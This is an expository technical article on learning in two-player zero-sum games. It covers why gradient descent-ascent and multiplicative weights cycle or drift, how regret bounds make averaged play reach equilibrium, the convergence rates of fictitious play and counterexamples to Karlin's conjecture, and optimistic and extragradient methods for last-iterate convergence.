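The 2 × 2 game from the first section, with payoffs 2 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row, shows how old data can mislead a learner. Suppose the second player chooses Left 80% of the time at first. Top then earns 1.4 on average and Bottom −0.6. The second player notices and switches to choosing Left only 20% of the time, so Top earns −0.4 and Bottom 0.6. A first player who averages equally over both periods estimates 0.5 for Top and 0 for Bottom, and so prefers Top even though it is now losing. Discarding the old data fixes this error, but then each player is responding to whatever the other did last.

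### Best responses that chase each other

In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. If two players both start with rock and each then switches to the best response to the other's last move, both play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every round is a draw, so a designer who watches only the score sees a steady zero, even though each player's exploitability stays at 1, the highest possible.

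The 2 × 2 game has a similar loop when the players take turns switching actions to improve their own payoffs. From Top and Left, the second player moves to Right and turns a loss of 2 into a gain of 1. The first player then moves to Bottom, which turns −1 into 1. The second player returns to Left, turning −1 into 1, and the first player returns to Top, turning −1 into 2, so both players are back where they started.

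A single agent in a fixed environment cannot go in circles, because each improvement raises the same total reward and the agent never returns to a policy it has improved on. In a zero-sum game, the agents' rewards always sum to zero, so they have no shared total to raise. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures of single-agent methods in self-play to cycling best responses, and attributes the cycling to hidden information, which it defines to include simultaneous moves. Such training can end with a policy that is as exploitable as the game allows.

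### Gradient steps on *xy*

Agents can also go in circles when they learn in small steps instead of jumping to a best response. In gradient descent-ascent, each player repeatedly changes its strategy slightly in the direction that most improves its own payoff, given the other's current strategy. The standard test case is *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*, where one player chooses the number *x* to make *f* small and the other chooses *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, because if either number is zero, the other player cannot change the payoff.

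The 2 × 2 game has the same form. If the first player chooses Top with probability *p* and the second chooses Left with probability *q*, the first player's average payoff is 1/5 + 5(*p* − 2/5)(*q* − 2/5). Apart from the constants, this is the product of the two players' distances from equilibrium.

The slope of *xy* is *y* in the *x* direction and *x* in the *y* direction. With step size η, the players' simultaneous updates are:

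- *x* becomes *x* − η*y*
- *y* becomes *y* + η*x*

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is (*x* − η*y*)² + (*y* + η*x*)². When we multiply this out, the terms −2η*xy* and +2η*xy* cancel, leaving (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²). Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², wherever the players are. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this calculation to explain why training is unstable when one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps it is 2.70 times its starting value, so the distance is about 1.64 times as large, and the players have gone around the equilibrium about one and a half times.

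If the players could adjust continuously, their path would be a closed circle. The rate of change of *x* would be −*y* and that of *y* would be *x*, so *x*² + *y*² would change at the rate −2*xy* + 2*xy* = 0. A finite step follows the tangent to the circle at the current point, so it always ends outside the circle. Smaller steps reduce this error but do not remove it. With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 37% on each trip around it, and with η = 0.01 by about 3%, though each trip then takes about 630 steps instead of 63.

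The squared distance grows similarly in other games without limits on the strategies. If *x* and *y* are lists of numbers and a matrix *B* holds the payoffs for each pair of entries, then *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives a growth factor of 1 + η²σ² per step, where η is the step size and σ is the most that *B* can stretch a vector. In the 2 × 2 game σ is 5, so a step size of 0.02 gives the same 1% growth as before. Players who start 0.1 away from equilibrium need roughly 300 steps to reach the edge, where one of the probabilities hits zero. Clipping the probabilities at zero stops the growth, but the players still don't settle at equilibrium, because any nearby pair of strategies moves outwards again.

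If the players take turns, so that the second player sees the new *x* before updating *y*, they no longer spiral away from equilibrium, but they don't converge to it either. The quantity *x*² + *y*² − η*xy* never changes, so the path stays on an ellipse that is nearly a circle. With η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium varies by only about 5%. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) show in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that strategies under alternating updates remain bounded and cycle. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* that the average of the players' strategies does approach equilibrium.

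### Recurrence in continuous time

A large family of learning rules, known as regularised learning, circles in a similar way to the *xy* example. Each player keeps a score for every action, equal to the total payoff the action would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mixture that maximises the expected score minus a penalty that keeps the mixture from jumping to a single action. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by *e*^(ε × payoff) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the 2 × 2 game, if both players start with even mixtures and ε = 0.1, Top earns 0.5 and Bottom 0, so the probability of Top rises from 0.5 to about 0.512.

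*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that these rules are recurrent in two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium (one that uses every action). From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

The proof uses a quantity analogous to *x*² + *y*². At an interior equilibrium, each player's mixture earns exactly the value of the game against anything the opponent does. Let *u* be the first player's current payoff and *v* the value. The first player is doing better than the equilibrium mixture would by *u* − *v*, and the second by *v* − *u*. These sum to zero, so a certain measure of the pair's distance from equilibrium stays constant. The gaps between a player's scores therefore stay bounded. Each player's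 scores also change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's mixture, so the motion preserves the volume of any set of starting points. Poincaré showed in 1890 that bounded, volume-preserving motion must keep returning near its start.

If no equilibrium uses every action, the probability of any action that no equilibrium uses shrinks to zero, and play circles among the remaining actions. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that lost to the other three, players would eventually almost never choose it, and play would still circle among rock, paper and scissors. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

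The theorem assumes continuous time and players who see what every action would have earned, so it does not cover bandit feedback. It also gives no limit on how long a return takes, and a recurrent path need not be a simple loop. Earlier simulations by Sato and others produced chaotic paths in continuous-time versions of rock-paper-scissors.

### Drift to the boundary in discrete time

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that when agents learn in discrete steps, as they do on a computer, multiplicative weights moves away from an interior equilibrium and towards the boundary, where at least one action has probability zero. They measure distance from the equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite when a player's strategy gives probability zero to an action that the equilibrium uses. The result holds even if the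 two players use different step sizes or the step sizes decrease over time.

Cheung independently proved the constant-step version in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, and his argument shows where the drift comes from. The quantity that stays constant in continuous time rises in every round except at equilibrium, by an amount that depends on how much the payoffs of a player's actions differ. So for any threshold, however small, there is a time after which some action's probability is always below it. Tiny steps do not prevent this, because the errors all go in the same direction and add up without limit.

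Play that converges to the boundary need not settle at a point on it. Cheung also showed that if the only equilibrium is interior and the step size is small enough, the probabilities of at least two actions swing forever between nearly zero and some fixed positive level.

These proofs assume that players see exact payoffs against the opponent's full mixture, whereas real players see one sampled action at a time. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that the drift persists when players learn from sampled actions. These results are consistent with the claim that multiplicative weights "converges to equilibrium" in zero-sum games, because that claim is about the average of past play.

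### Chaos

Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* that small differences in the players' scores can grow quickly under multiplicative weights, which makes play hard to predict in the same way that small measurement errors make weather hard to forecast. In the space of these scores, a small cloud of starting points grows exponentially in volume, so some runs that begin almost identically end up far apart, and even a computer's rounding errors matter. The time a small difference takes to double is at most proportional to 1/ε².

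In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, the volume near equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1 + ε² per round. This matches the *xy* example because in both cases the volume would stay constant in continuous time, and the discrete steps add a second-order error.

The theorem requires a non-trivial game. In a trivial game, the two players' choices contribute separately to the payoff, so each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. The theorem also requires small steps (at most 1/512 when each player has two actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1), and the growth lasts only while every probability stays above some floor. Near the boundary, a spread in scores may make no difference to play. Whether rock's score leads by 50 or by 60 after scaling, the player chooses rock practically every time. Cheung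 and Piliouras give examples of this in a follow-up, *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020).

The follow-up also shows that, arbitrarily close to the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, there are starting points from which the players drift until both put almost all their probability on a single action. They can stay there a long time because, with payoffs between −1 and 1, a probability can grow by a factor of at most *e*^(2ε) per round. At ε = 0.01, an action that has fallen to one in a million needs more than 500 rounds to climb back to 1/20. The theorem guarantees that such starting points exist near any given point, but not that every starting point behaves this way.

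All of these results concern matrix games, where each player's payoff is linear in that player's own mixture. A neural network's payoff is not linear in its weights. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras found that gradient descent-ascent in games without this linearity can cycle or settle at points that are not equilibria, so convergence there does not prove that training has succeeded.

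Whether agents cycle depends on the learning rule as well as the game. Zhang and Stella study the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory that, in continuous time, converges to equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games without any added penalty.

### Policies that cannot randomise

Some learners fail for a reason unrelated to circling. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the total future reward for every action in every state, then plays the action with the highest estimate, so its policy is deterministic apart from some random exploration. Rudolph and colleagues point out that such methods cannot express a mixed strategy, so in many games they cannot have low exploitability however long they train. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks rock 90% of the time and a random action otherwise loses an average of 0.9 per round to an opponent who always picks paper.

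Even with perfect estimates of its action values, a player could not work out its equilibrium strategy from them. At the equilibrium of the 2 × 2 game, Top and Bottom both earn exactly 1/5, yet the player must choose them with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5. Those probabilities depend on what would make the opponent indifferent between its own actions, which the player's action values do not record. Turn-based games where both sides see everything, such as chess and Go, avoid this problem because they have an optimal deterministic strategy.

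A policy gradient method, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, can represent the equilibrium, while a Q-learner that always plays its highest-valued action cannot if the equilibrium requires mixing actions. If two policy gradient players started exactly at the equilibrium, every action they used would have the same expected payoff, and the exact gradients would leave their policies unchanged. But any small disturbance would send them circling.

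The two failures often occur together. For example, two Q-learners in rock-paper-scissors may also chase each other from rock to paper to scissors. Over many rounds, each might play every action a third of the time, which matches the equilibrium frequencies, but an opponent who knew its current policy would still win nearly every round.

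## When does the average of past play reach equilibrium?

Learners whose strategies cycle can still play each action with its equilibrium frequency over many rounds, so averaging all their past play may give an equilibrium.

The average of past play does not always reach equilibrium. In the 2 × 2 game with payoffs 2 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row, players who take turns switching to the better action cycle through all four cells. If they spend one round in each cell, both average strategies are even mixtures, and that pair has a duality gap of 0.5. Whether the average reaches equilibrium depends on the players' regret.

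### Regret

A player's regret is the total payoff the best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play, minus the total the player earned. On one trip around the four cells, the first player collects 2 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Always choosing Top would have earned 2, so the first player's regret is 1. The second player loses 1 in total but would have broken even by always choosing Right, so the second player's regret is also 1. The two regrets add to 2, and dividing by the four rounds gives 0.5, the duality gap of the average strategies.

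The same equality holds for any sequence of play in any matrix game. Let *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ be the two players' mixtures in round *t*, let *A*(*p*, *q*) be the first player's average payoff, and let *p̄* and *q̄* be the averages of the mixtures over *T* rounds. The regrets are:

- First player: max over *p* of Σ *A*(*p*, *q*ₜ), minus Σ *A*(*p*ₜ, *q*ₜ)
- Second player: Σ *A*(*p*ₜ, *q*ₜ), minus min over *q* of Σ *A*(*p*ₜ, *q*)

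When we add the two players' regrets, the payoffs Σ *A*(*p*ₜ, *q*ₜ) cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The payoff is linear in each player's mixture, so Σ *A*(*p*, *q*ₜ) equals *T* times *A*(*p*, *q̄*), and Σ *A*(*p*ₜ, *q*) equals *T* times *A*(*p̄*, *q*). Dividing the summed regret by the number of rounds *T* therefore gives max *A*(*p*, *q̄*) − min *A*(*p̄*, *q*), which is the duality gap of the average strategies.

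In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium if both players' regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, even if their current strategies cycle forever. The sum of the two regrets equals *T* times the duality gap of the average strategies, so it is never negative, although one player's regret can be. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, credit this method to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999).

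### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights, the learning rule that drifts away from equilibrium in the previous section, guarantees that regret grows slowly. In Freund and Schapire's (1996) version, from *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, each action's weight starts at 1 and is multiplied by *e*^(ε × payoff) after every round. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight.

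Suppose there are *n* actions and the payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The sum of the weights starts at *n*. In each round it grows by a factor of at most *e*^(ε × the player's average payoff + ε²/8). After *T* rounds the sum is still at least as large as the best action's own weight, which is *e*^(ε × that action's total payoff). Taking logarithms and dividing by ε gives:

regret ≤ (ln *n*)/ε + ε*T*/8

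The first term is large when ε is small, because the player is slow to move towards good actions, and the second is large when ε is large, because the player overreacts in every round. Setting ε = √(8 ln *n*/*T*) balances the two terms and keeps the regret to at most √(*T* ln *n*/2). Freund and Schapire's published bound is about twice as large.

If both players use this rule with *n* actions each, the duality gap of their averages after *T* rounds is at most √(2 ln *n*/*T*). With ten actions, this bound is about 0.021 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after about 4.6 million. The number of actions matters much less than the accuracy, since a thousand actions need only three times as many rounds as ten to reach the same bound.

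The bound holds against any opponent, which partly addresses the old criticism that equilibrium play is too defensive. If the opponent always chooses Left in the 2 × 2 game, a multiplicative-weights player's average payoff rises towards 2, the payoff of the best fixed action, while the equilibrium mixture earns 1/5.

Freund and Schapire also used the bound to prove the minimax theorem. In their proof, one player uses multiplicative weights, and the other sees the current mixture and best responds to it in every round. The best responder's regret is never positive, because in each round it does at least as well as any fixed strategy. The duality gap of the averages is therefore at most the learner's average regret, which shrinks to zero, so the max min and the min max are equal. If the best responder plays a single action in each round, its average strategy contains at most *T* different actions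 after *T* rounds, which is useful when the full list of actions is too long to write down.

With a fixed step size ε, the regret bound cannot guarantee a gap below ε/4, however long play lasts. A better analysis cannot remove the √*T* in general. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) reports that Chen and Peng used a 2 × 2 game in 2020 to prove that the regret of ordinary multiplicative weights can grow as fast as √*T*.

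### Counting the latest payoff twice

No learning rule can guarantee regret below the order of √*T* against every opponent. In self-play, however, the opponent is another learner that changes its strategy gradually, so the payoffs in one round are a good forecast of the payoffs in the next. An optimistic learner adds up all the payoffs so far, counts the latest round a second time as a forecast of the next, and chooses its mixed strategy from the result.

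Let *u*ₜ be the payoff an action would have earned in round *t*. After that round, the learner removes its old guess *u*ₜ₋₁ from the action's running total, adds the true payoff *u*ₜ, and adds *u*ₜ again as its guess for the next round. Optimistic multiplicative weights therefore multiplies the action's probability by *e*^(ε(2*u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁)) and rescales, whereas the ordinary version multiplies by *e*^(ε*u*ₜ).

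Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, showed why this small change helps so much. For optimistic multiplicative weights, their bound on one player's regret has three parts:

- a fixed cost of (ln *n*)/ε,
- plus ε times the sum of the squared forecast errors,
- minus 1/(4ε) times the sum of the squared changes in the player's own mixture.

The forecast is wrong only if the opponent has changed its mixture, and with payoffs between 0 and 1 the error is at most the size of that change. When the two regret bounds are added, the negative term for each player's movement can therefore offset the positive term for the other player's forecast errors. At ε = 1/2 the negative terms are at least as large as the positive ones, and only the fixed terms remain. The two regrets then sum to at most 4 ln *n*, however many rounds the players play, and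 the duality gap of the averages is at most 4 ln *n*/*T*. With ten actions, a gap of 0.001 takes about 9,200 rounds instead of 4.6 million. Ordinary multiplicative weights has no such cancellation, because its bound contains the size of the payoffs in place of the forecast errors.

When the average of past play approaches equilibrium at a 1/*T* rate over *T* steps, reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε steps. Nemirovski's and Nesterov's first-order methods need the same number, a connection that Syrgkanis and colleagues trace. Daskalakis and coauthors first reached the 1/*T* rate with a version of Nesterov's method that two players can run separately, though its steps are somewhat unnatural. Rakhlin and Sridharan then got the same rate by counting the last payoff twice. Syrgkanis and colleagues extended the idea to a class of learning rules, and the two players can use different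 rules from that class.

The fast rate requires both players to use such a rule, because a hostile opponent can make every forecast wrong. Syrgkanis and colleagues therefore add a wrapper that adjusts the step size when forecasts fail, which keeps the regret near √*T* against any opponent. Every result so far assumes that players see what all their actions would have earned, so none covers bandit feedback.

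Even when the sum of the players' regrets is bounded, one player can have large regret if the other's is very negative. This does not affect the equilibrium guarantee, but it matters to the player with the large regret. Soleymani and Piliouras give a rule that uses only the latest payoffs as its forecast and keeps each player's regret below a constant, which is about 580 for two players with ten actions each.

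*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) describes regret minimisation as the most effective approach to solving zero-sum games in practice, and the leading methods for poker also use it.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, is older and simpler. In every round, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far and plays a best response to those frequencies. It doesn't require a step size or action probabilities.

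The table shows the first 16 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Both players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, so they always choose the same action. Each list gives the numbers for rock, paper and scissors in that order.

| Rounds | Both choose | Times chosen so far | What each action would have earned | Duality gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
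| 2–4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 5–9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| 10–16 | rock | 8, 3, 5 | 2, 3, −5 | 0.375 |

The runs last 1, 3, 5 and 7 rounds, and Wang (2025) explains in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that this pattern continues, so the first *m* runs take *m*² rounds. The largest total in the fourth column rises by 2 every three runs, so after *t* rounds it is about (2/3)√*t*. Since both players have the same average strategy, the duality gap is twice this total divided by *t*, or about 1.33/√*t*. After 900 rounds, each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, and the gap is 0.044.

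Fictitious play has no regret guarantee against an arbitrary opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the rule can predict the player's next action and beat it every time, so the player loses 1 per round. The payoffs of rock, paper and scissors against any action sum to zero, so at least one of the three, played in every round, would have broken even or better. The player's regret is then at least 1 per round. A proof that fictitious play converges therefore has to use the assumption that both players follow the rule.

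*An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) gives such a proof by induction on the size of the game. It shows that the total gap, which is the duality gap times the number of rounds *t*, grows more slowly than ε*t* for every positive ε. A game with one action per player has no gap. For a larger game, suppose the claim holds for every game with fewer actions. Then for some window length *w*, the total gap grows by less than ε*w*/2 over *w* rounds of any smaller game. The proof divides play into windows of *w* rounds, and *a* denotes the size of the largest payoff.

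- If some action is never a best response during a window, the players act as if it did not exist. They are playing a smaller game, so the total gap grows by less than ε*w*/2.
- If every action is a best response at some point in a window, the actions' totals must lie close together at the end of it, because no total changes by more than *a* per round. The total gap is then at most 4*aw*, however long the players have already been playing.

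After *t* rounds the total gap is therefore at most 4*aw* + ε*t*/2, which is less than ε*t* once *t* exceeds 8*aw*/ε.

Robinson did not state a rate, but her induction implies one. Each action it removes multiplies the required number of rounds by a factor proportional to 1/ε, and reducing an *m* × *n* game to a single cell removes *m* + *n* − 2 actions. The duality gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)), up to a constant. For a 10 × 10 game the exponent is −1/18, so halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds.

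### Karlin's conjecture

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at the rate *t*^(−1/2) in every game, which would mean that halving the gap takes only four times as many rounds. Multiplicative weights has the same rate, and a continuous-time version of fictitious play is even faster, at 1/*t*, which supported the conjecture. So did simulations, which repeatedly showed *t*^(−1/2).

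*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved the conjecture when players may break ties arbitrarily. In its game, each player chooses one of *n* actions, and the first player receives 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. With suitable tie-breaking, the gap shrinks only as fast as *t*^(−1/*n*).

For three actions, the construction starts when the first player has used all three equally often. The first player then repeats the third action while the second player uses the other two, until the second player's three counts are equal. After that, both players use only the first two actions and follow a slow run of the two-action game, which adds its own gap to the total. This run ends with the first player's counts equal again, so the players can repeat the process. Slow runs for three actions fit inside runs for four in the same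 way.

At many steps in this construction, the players must choose whichever tied action is worst for convergence, and their way of breaking ties changes over time. Daskalakis and Pan therefore left open a weaker form of the conjecture, in which players break ties at random or by a fixed order. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) showed that, with a fixed order, play converges at the rate *t*^(−1/2) in the game Daskalakis and Pan used. The same rate holds in every game where the payoff is positive when the players choose the same action and zero otherwise.

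*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves the same rate for weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions, where each action beats one neighbour on a ring and loses to the other. The players must start from the same strategy and share a tie-breaking rule, which can be any rule. The result extends to gradient descent with a large constant step size, which behaves much like fictitious play in these games. Regret theory normally relies on small steps, but here a large step makes the cycles regular enough to analyse.

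### Games that slow fictitious play down

Wang disproved the weaker form of the conjecture with a 10 × 10 game in which the gap shrinks as *t*^(−1/3). No ties occur after the first round, so no tie-breaking rule can make the gap shrink faster.

The construction uses the fact that the largest total grows more and more slowly in rock-paper-scissors. The gap is twice this total divided by the number of rounds, so convergence is slow only if the total keeps growing quickly. In rock-paper-scissors, the total grows only when players switch actions, which they do often at first and less often as their runs of the same action get longer.

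Wang's game contains three copies of rock-paper-scissors, plus one action that both players use only in the first round. While the players use one copy, the coupling payoffs between the copies raise the totals of the next copy's actions and lower those of the third, until the next copy overtakes and play moves there. By the time the players return to a copy, play in the others has undone much of its progress, so it restarts with shorter runs than it would have had without the interruption. Phase *k* lasts on the order of *k*² rounds and raises the largest total by order *k*. After *k* phases, the largest total is of order *k*² and the number of rounds *t* is of order *k*³, so the gap is of order 1/*k*, or *t*^(−1/3). From Wang's formulas, the gap after about 38 million rounds is 0.0011, roughly five times the gap in ordinary rock-paper-scissors after the same number of rounds.

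In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (4 November 2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed that convergence can be slower than *t*^(−1/3). For every whole number *k* of at least 2, they constructed a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as *t*^(−1/*k*). The players' first action is prescribed, and after that every best response is unique. The researchers developed the games with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

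Their method turns a slow game into a slower one by adding actions around it. Starting from rock-paper-scissors, the enlarged game runs through a repeating sequence of three stages:

1. In stretch number *q*, the players follow the original game through *q* consecutive cycles, each with runs whose length is proportional to *q*. This takes on the order of *q*² rounds and raises the largest total by *q*.
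2. An added "endpoint" action has a total that stays just below the leader's throughout the stretch and overtakes it at the end. Both players choose it once.
3. Two groups of added "reset" actions then take turns. The first group lowers the totals of the old actions and the second raises them again. At the end, the differences between the old actions' totals are almost the same as at the start of the stretch, but all the totals are higher.

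Best responses depend only on differences between totals, so the next stretch starts with runs only slightly longer than those at the start of the last one. The reset also takes on the order of *q*² rounds. After *q* stretches, the largest total is of order *q*² and the time is of order *q*³, so their ratio is again of order *t*^(−1/3). The enlarged game has the properties needed to repeat the construction, which gives *t*^(−1/4), and so on. The payoffs stay fixed during play.

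The games stay fairly small, because going from *k* to *k* + 1 adds 2*k* + 3 actions per player. The game with rate *t*^(−1/4) has 20 actions per player, and the one with rate *t*^(−1/8) has 76. In the larger game, halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

It is not known how slowly play can converge in the worst game with a given number of actions. In this family the exponent shrinks roughly as 1 divided by the square root of the number of actions, while Robinson's bound allows it to shrink as 1 divided by the number itself. For 76 actions the family has an exponent of 1/8, and the bound permits anything down to 1/150. Smaller games can be as slow as those in the family, since Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono also give a 7 × 7 game with the rate *t*^(−1/3), where the main construction uses 11 actions. Nobody has a general description of the games in which Karlin's rate holds. These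 counterexamples need carefully tuned payoffs, and in Daskalakis and Pan's simulations of random games, the rate looked like *t*^(−1/2).

Small changes to fictitious play can make it converge faster. *Optimism Without Regularization* proves that if players count the latest round twice, the regret of fictitious play stays below a constant when each player has two actions, so the average converges at the rate 1/*T*. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, let the players give each new best response the weight that makes the duality gap smallest, subject to a small minimum weight. The gap then shrinks as 1/*T* in every game, but with a constant that depends on the game and can be large.

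The average strategy may never settle, even when the gap goes to zero. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) studies games in which one player has a range of optimal mixtures. In one of them, the first player can optimally choose Top with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. The average strategy in fictitious play approaches that range but keeps moving within or around it, whatever the tie-breaking rule. This does not make the final strategy worse, but a program cannot wait for the averages to settle before stopping.

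### Averages and neural networks

In a matrix game the average is easy to store, because each player needs only one running total per action. A neural network stores its policy in millions of weights, and averaging the weights does not average the behaviour. Take a network with a single weight *w* that chooses Heads with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*w*)). It chooses Heads 50% of the time with *w* = 0 and about 98% of the time with *w* = 4. The average of these two policies chooses Heads 74% of the time, but the average weight, *w* = 2, gives 88%.

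Averaging the output probabilities is not correct either when a game has several steps. Suppose a player first decides whether to enter a room and then whether to turn left or right inside. One policy always enters and turns left. Another never enters, but would turn right if it did. A player who picks one of these policies by a coin toss before each game always turns left inside the room, but averaging the two policies' probabilities would make the player turn left there only half the time. The correct average weights each policy's probabilities in a situation by how often that policy reaches it.

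One exact way to play the average is to save a copy of the network after every update and draw one at random at the start of each game. Ten thousand copies of a network with 100 million weights take up about four terabytes at 32 bits per weight. Another way is to train a second network to imitate the recorded past play, as neural versions of fictitious play do, but the imitation is imperfect, and opponents may be able to exploit its errors. Both approaches also include the network's earliest, nearly random play in the average, weighted by its share of the rounds.

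## How can the current strategies themselves be made to converge?

Training would be simpler if the latest strategies themselves approached equilibrium, because the designer could keep only the last network. This property is called last-iterate convergence. Plain gradient descent-ascent and multiplicative weights lack it, but fairly small changes to either rule can provide it.

### Using the slope at the next point

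On the game *xy*, gradient descent-ascent spirals outwards because each step follows the slope at the point where it starts. If each step used the slope at the point where it ends, the squared distance from equilibrium would be divided by 1 + η² instead of multiplied by it. The players cannot take this step directly because they would need to know the end point in advance, but they can approximate the step.

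The optimistic update, which counts the latest payoff twice, is one such approximation. On *xy* it becomes:

- *x* becomes *x* − η(2*y* − previous *y*)
- *y* becomes *y* + η(2*x* − previous *x*)

The quantity 2*y* − previous *y* is a guess at the next *y*, assuming *y* changes by as much as it did last time. With η = 0.1 and an ordinary first step, the squared distance soon shrinks by about 1% per step. After 100 steps, the distance is about 0.61 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times under the plain update.

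In the extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, players measure the next slope instead of guessing it. Each player takes a trial step, measures the slope there, and then uses that slope to take the real step from the starting point. On *xy*, each real step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, or 0.9901 at η = 0.1, which again leaves about 0.61 of the distance after 100 steps.

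Extragradient needs two slope measurements per step, and in a repeated game the trial step would take up a round of its own. Its regret can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds against a hostile opponent, according to *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The optimistic update avoids both problems. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) traces it to a 1980 paper by Popov, which proved that the current strategies converge if the step size is a small enough constant. Few researchers knew of Popov's result, and some later proved weaker versions of it.

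### How fast the last strategies converge

How fast extragradient converges depends on how strongly the players' choices interact. Suppose the payoff is σ*xy*, with both numbers between −1 and 1, so that the duality gap is σ(|*x*| + |*y*|). Extragradient then multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 1 − η²σ² per step, so the error shrinks geometrically for any fixed σ. But for any number of steps *T*, there is a game with σ = 1/(η√*T*) in which the distance after *T* steps is still about 0.61 of its starting value and the duality gap is of the order of 1/(η√*T*). A guarantee that holds for every game of a given size therefore cannot be better than 1/√*T* for this method.

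In *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) proved that both algorithms reach this 1/√*T* rate with a constant step size. Constraints, such as the requirement that probabilities cannot be negative, made the proof difficult. At an equilibrium on the boundary, the slope can be non-zero and point out of the allowed region, and the duality gap can rise from one step to the next. Their proof tracks the size of the slope after removing the part that points out of the region, a quantity that never rises under extragradient. The first version of the proof relied on a polynomial identity in 27 variables, which they found by computer.

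Wei and colleagues had already proved a geometric rate for optimistic gradient descent-ascent in every matrix game, without assuming a unique equilibrium. The fraction by which the error shrinks at each step depends on the payoff table and can be arbitrarily close to zero. Their bound is better for a long run on a fixed game, while the 1/√*T* bound is more informative for a short run on an unknown game.

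Anchoring improves extragradient's worst case by adding a pull back towards the player's starting point to each step. At step *t* the pull moves the player 1/(*t* + 2) of the way back, so it fades over time. On σ*xy*, the distance from equilibrium after *T* steps is at most about 2/(ησ*T*) times its starting value. Multiplying by σ to get the duality gap cancels the σ, so the gap is of the order of 1/(η*T*) however weak the interaction. On *xy* with η = 0.1, anchoring leaves about 0.15 of the starting distance after 100 steps, against 0.61 for extragradient. After 1,000 steps extragradient is closer, with 0.007 against 0.010, because its error shrinks geometrically. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng credit Yoon and Ryu with proving that 1/*T* is optimal for the size of the slope when there are no constraints.

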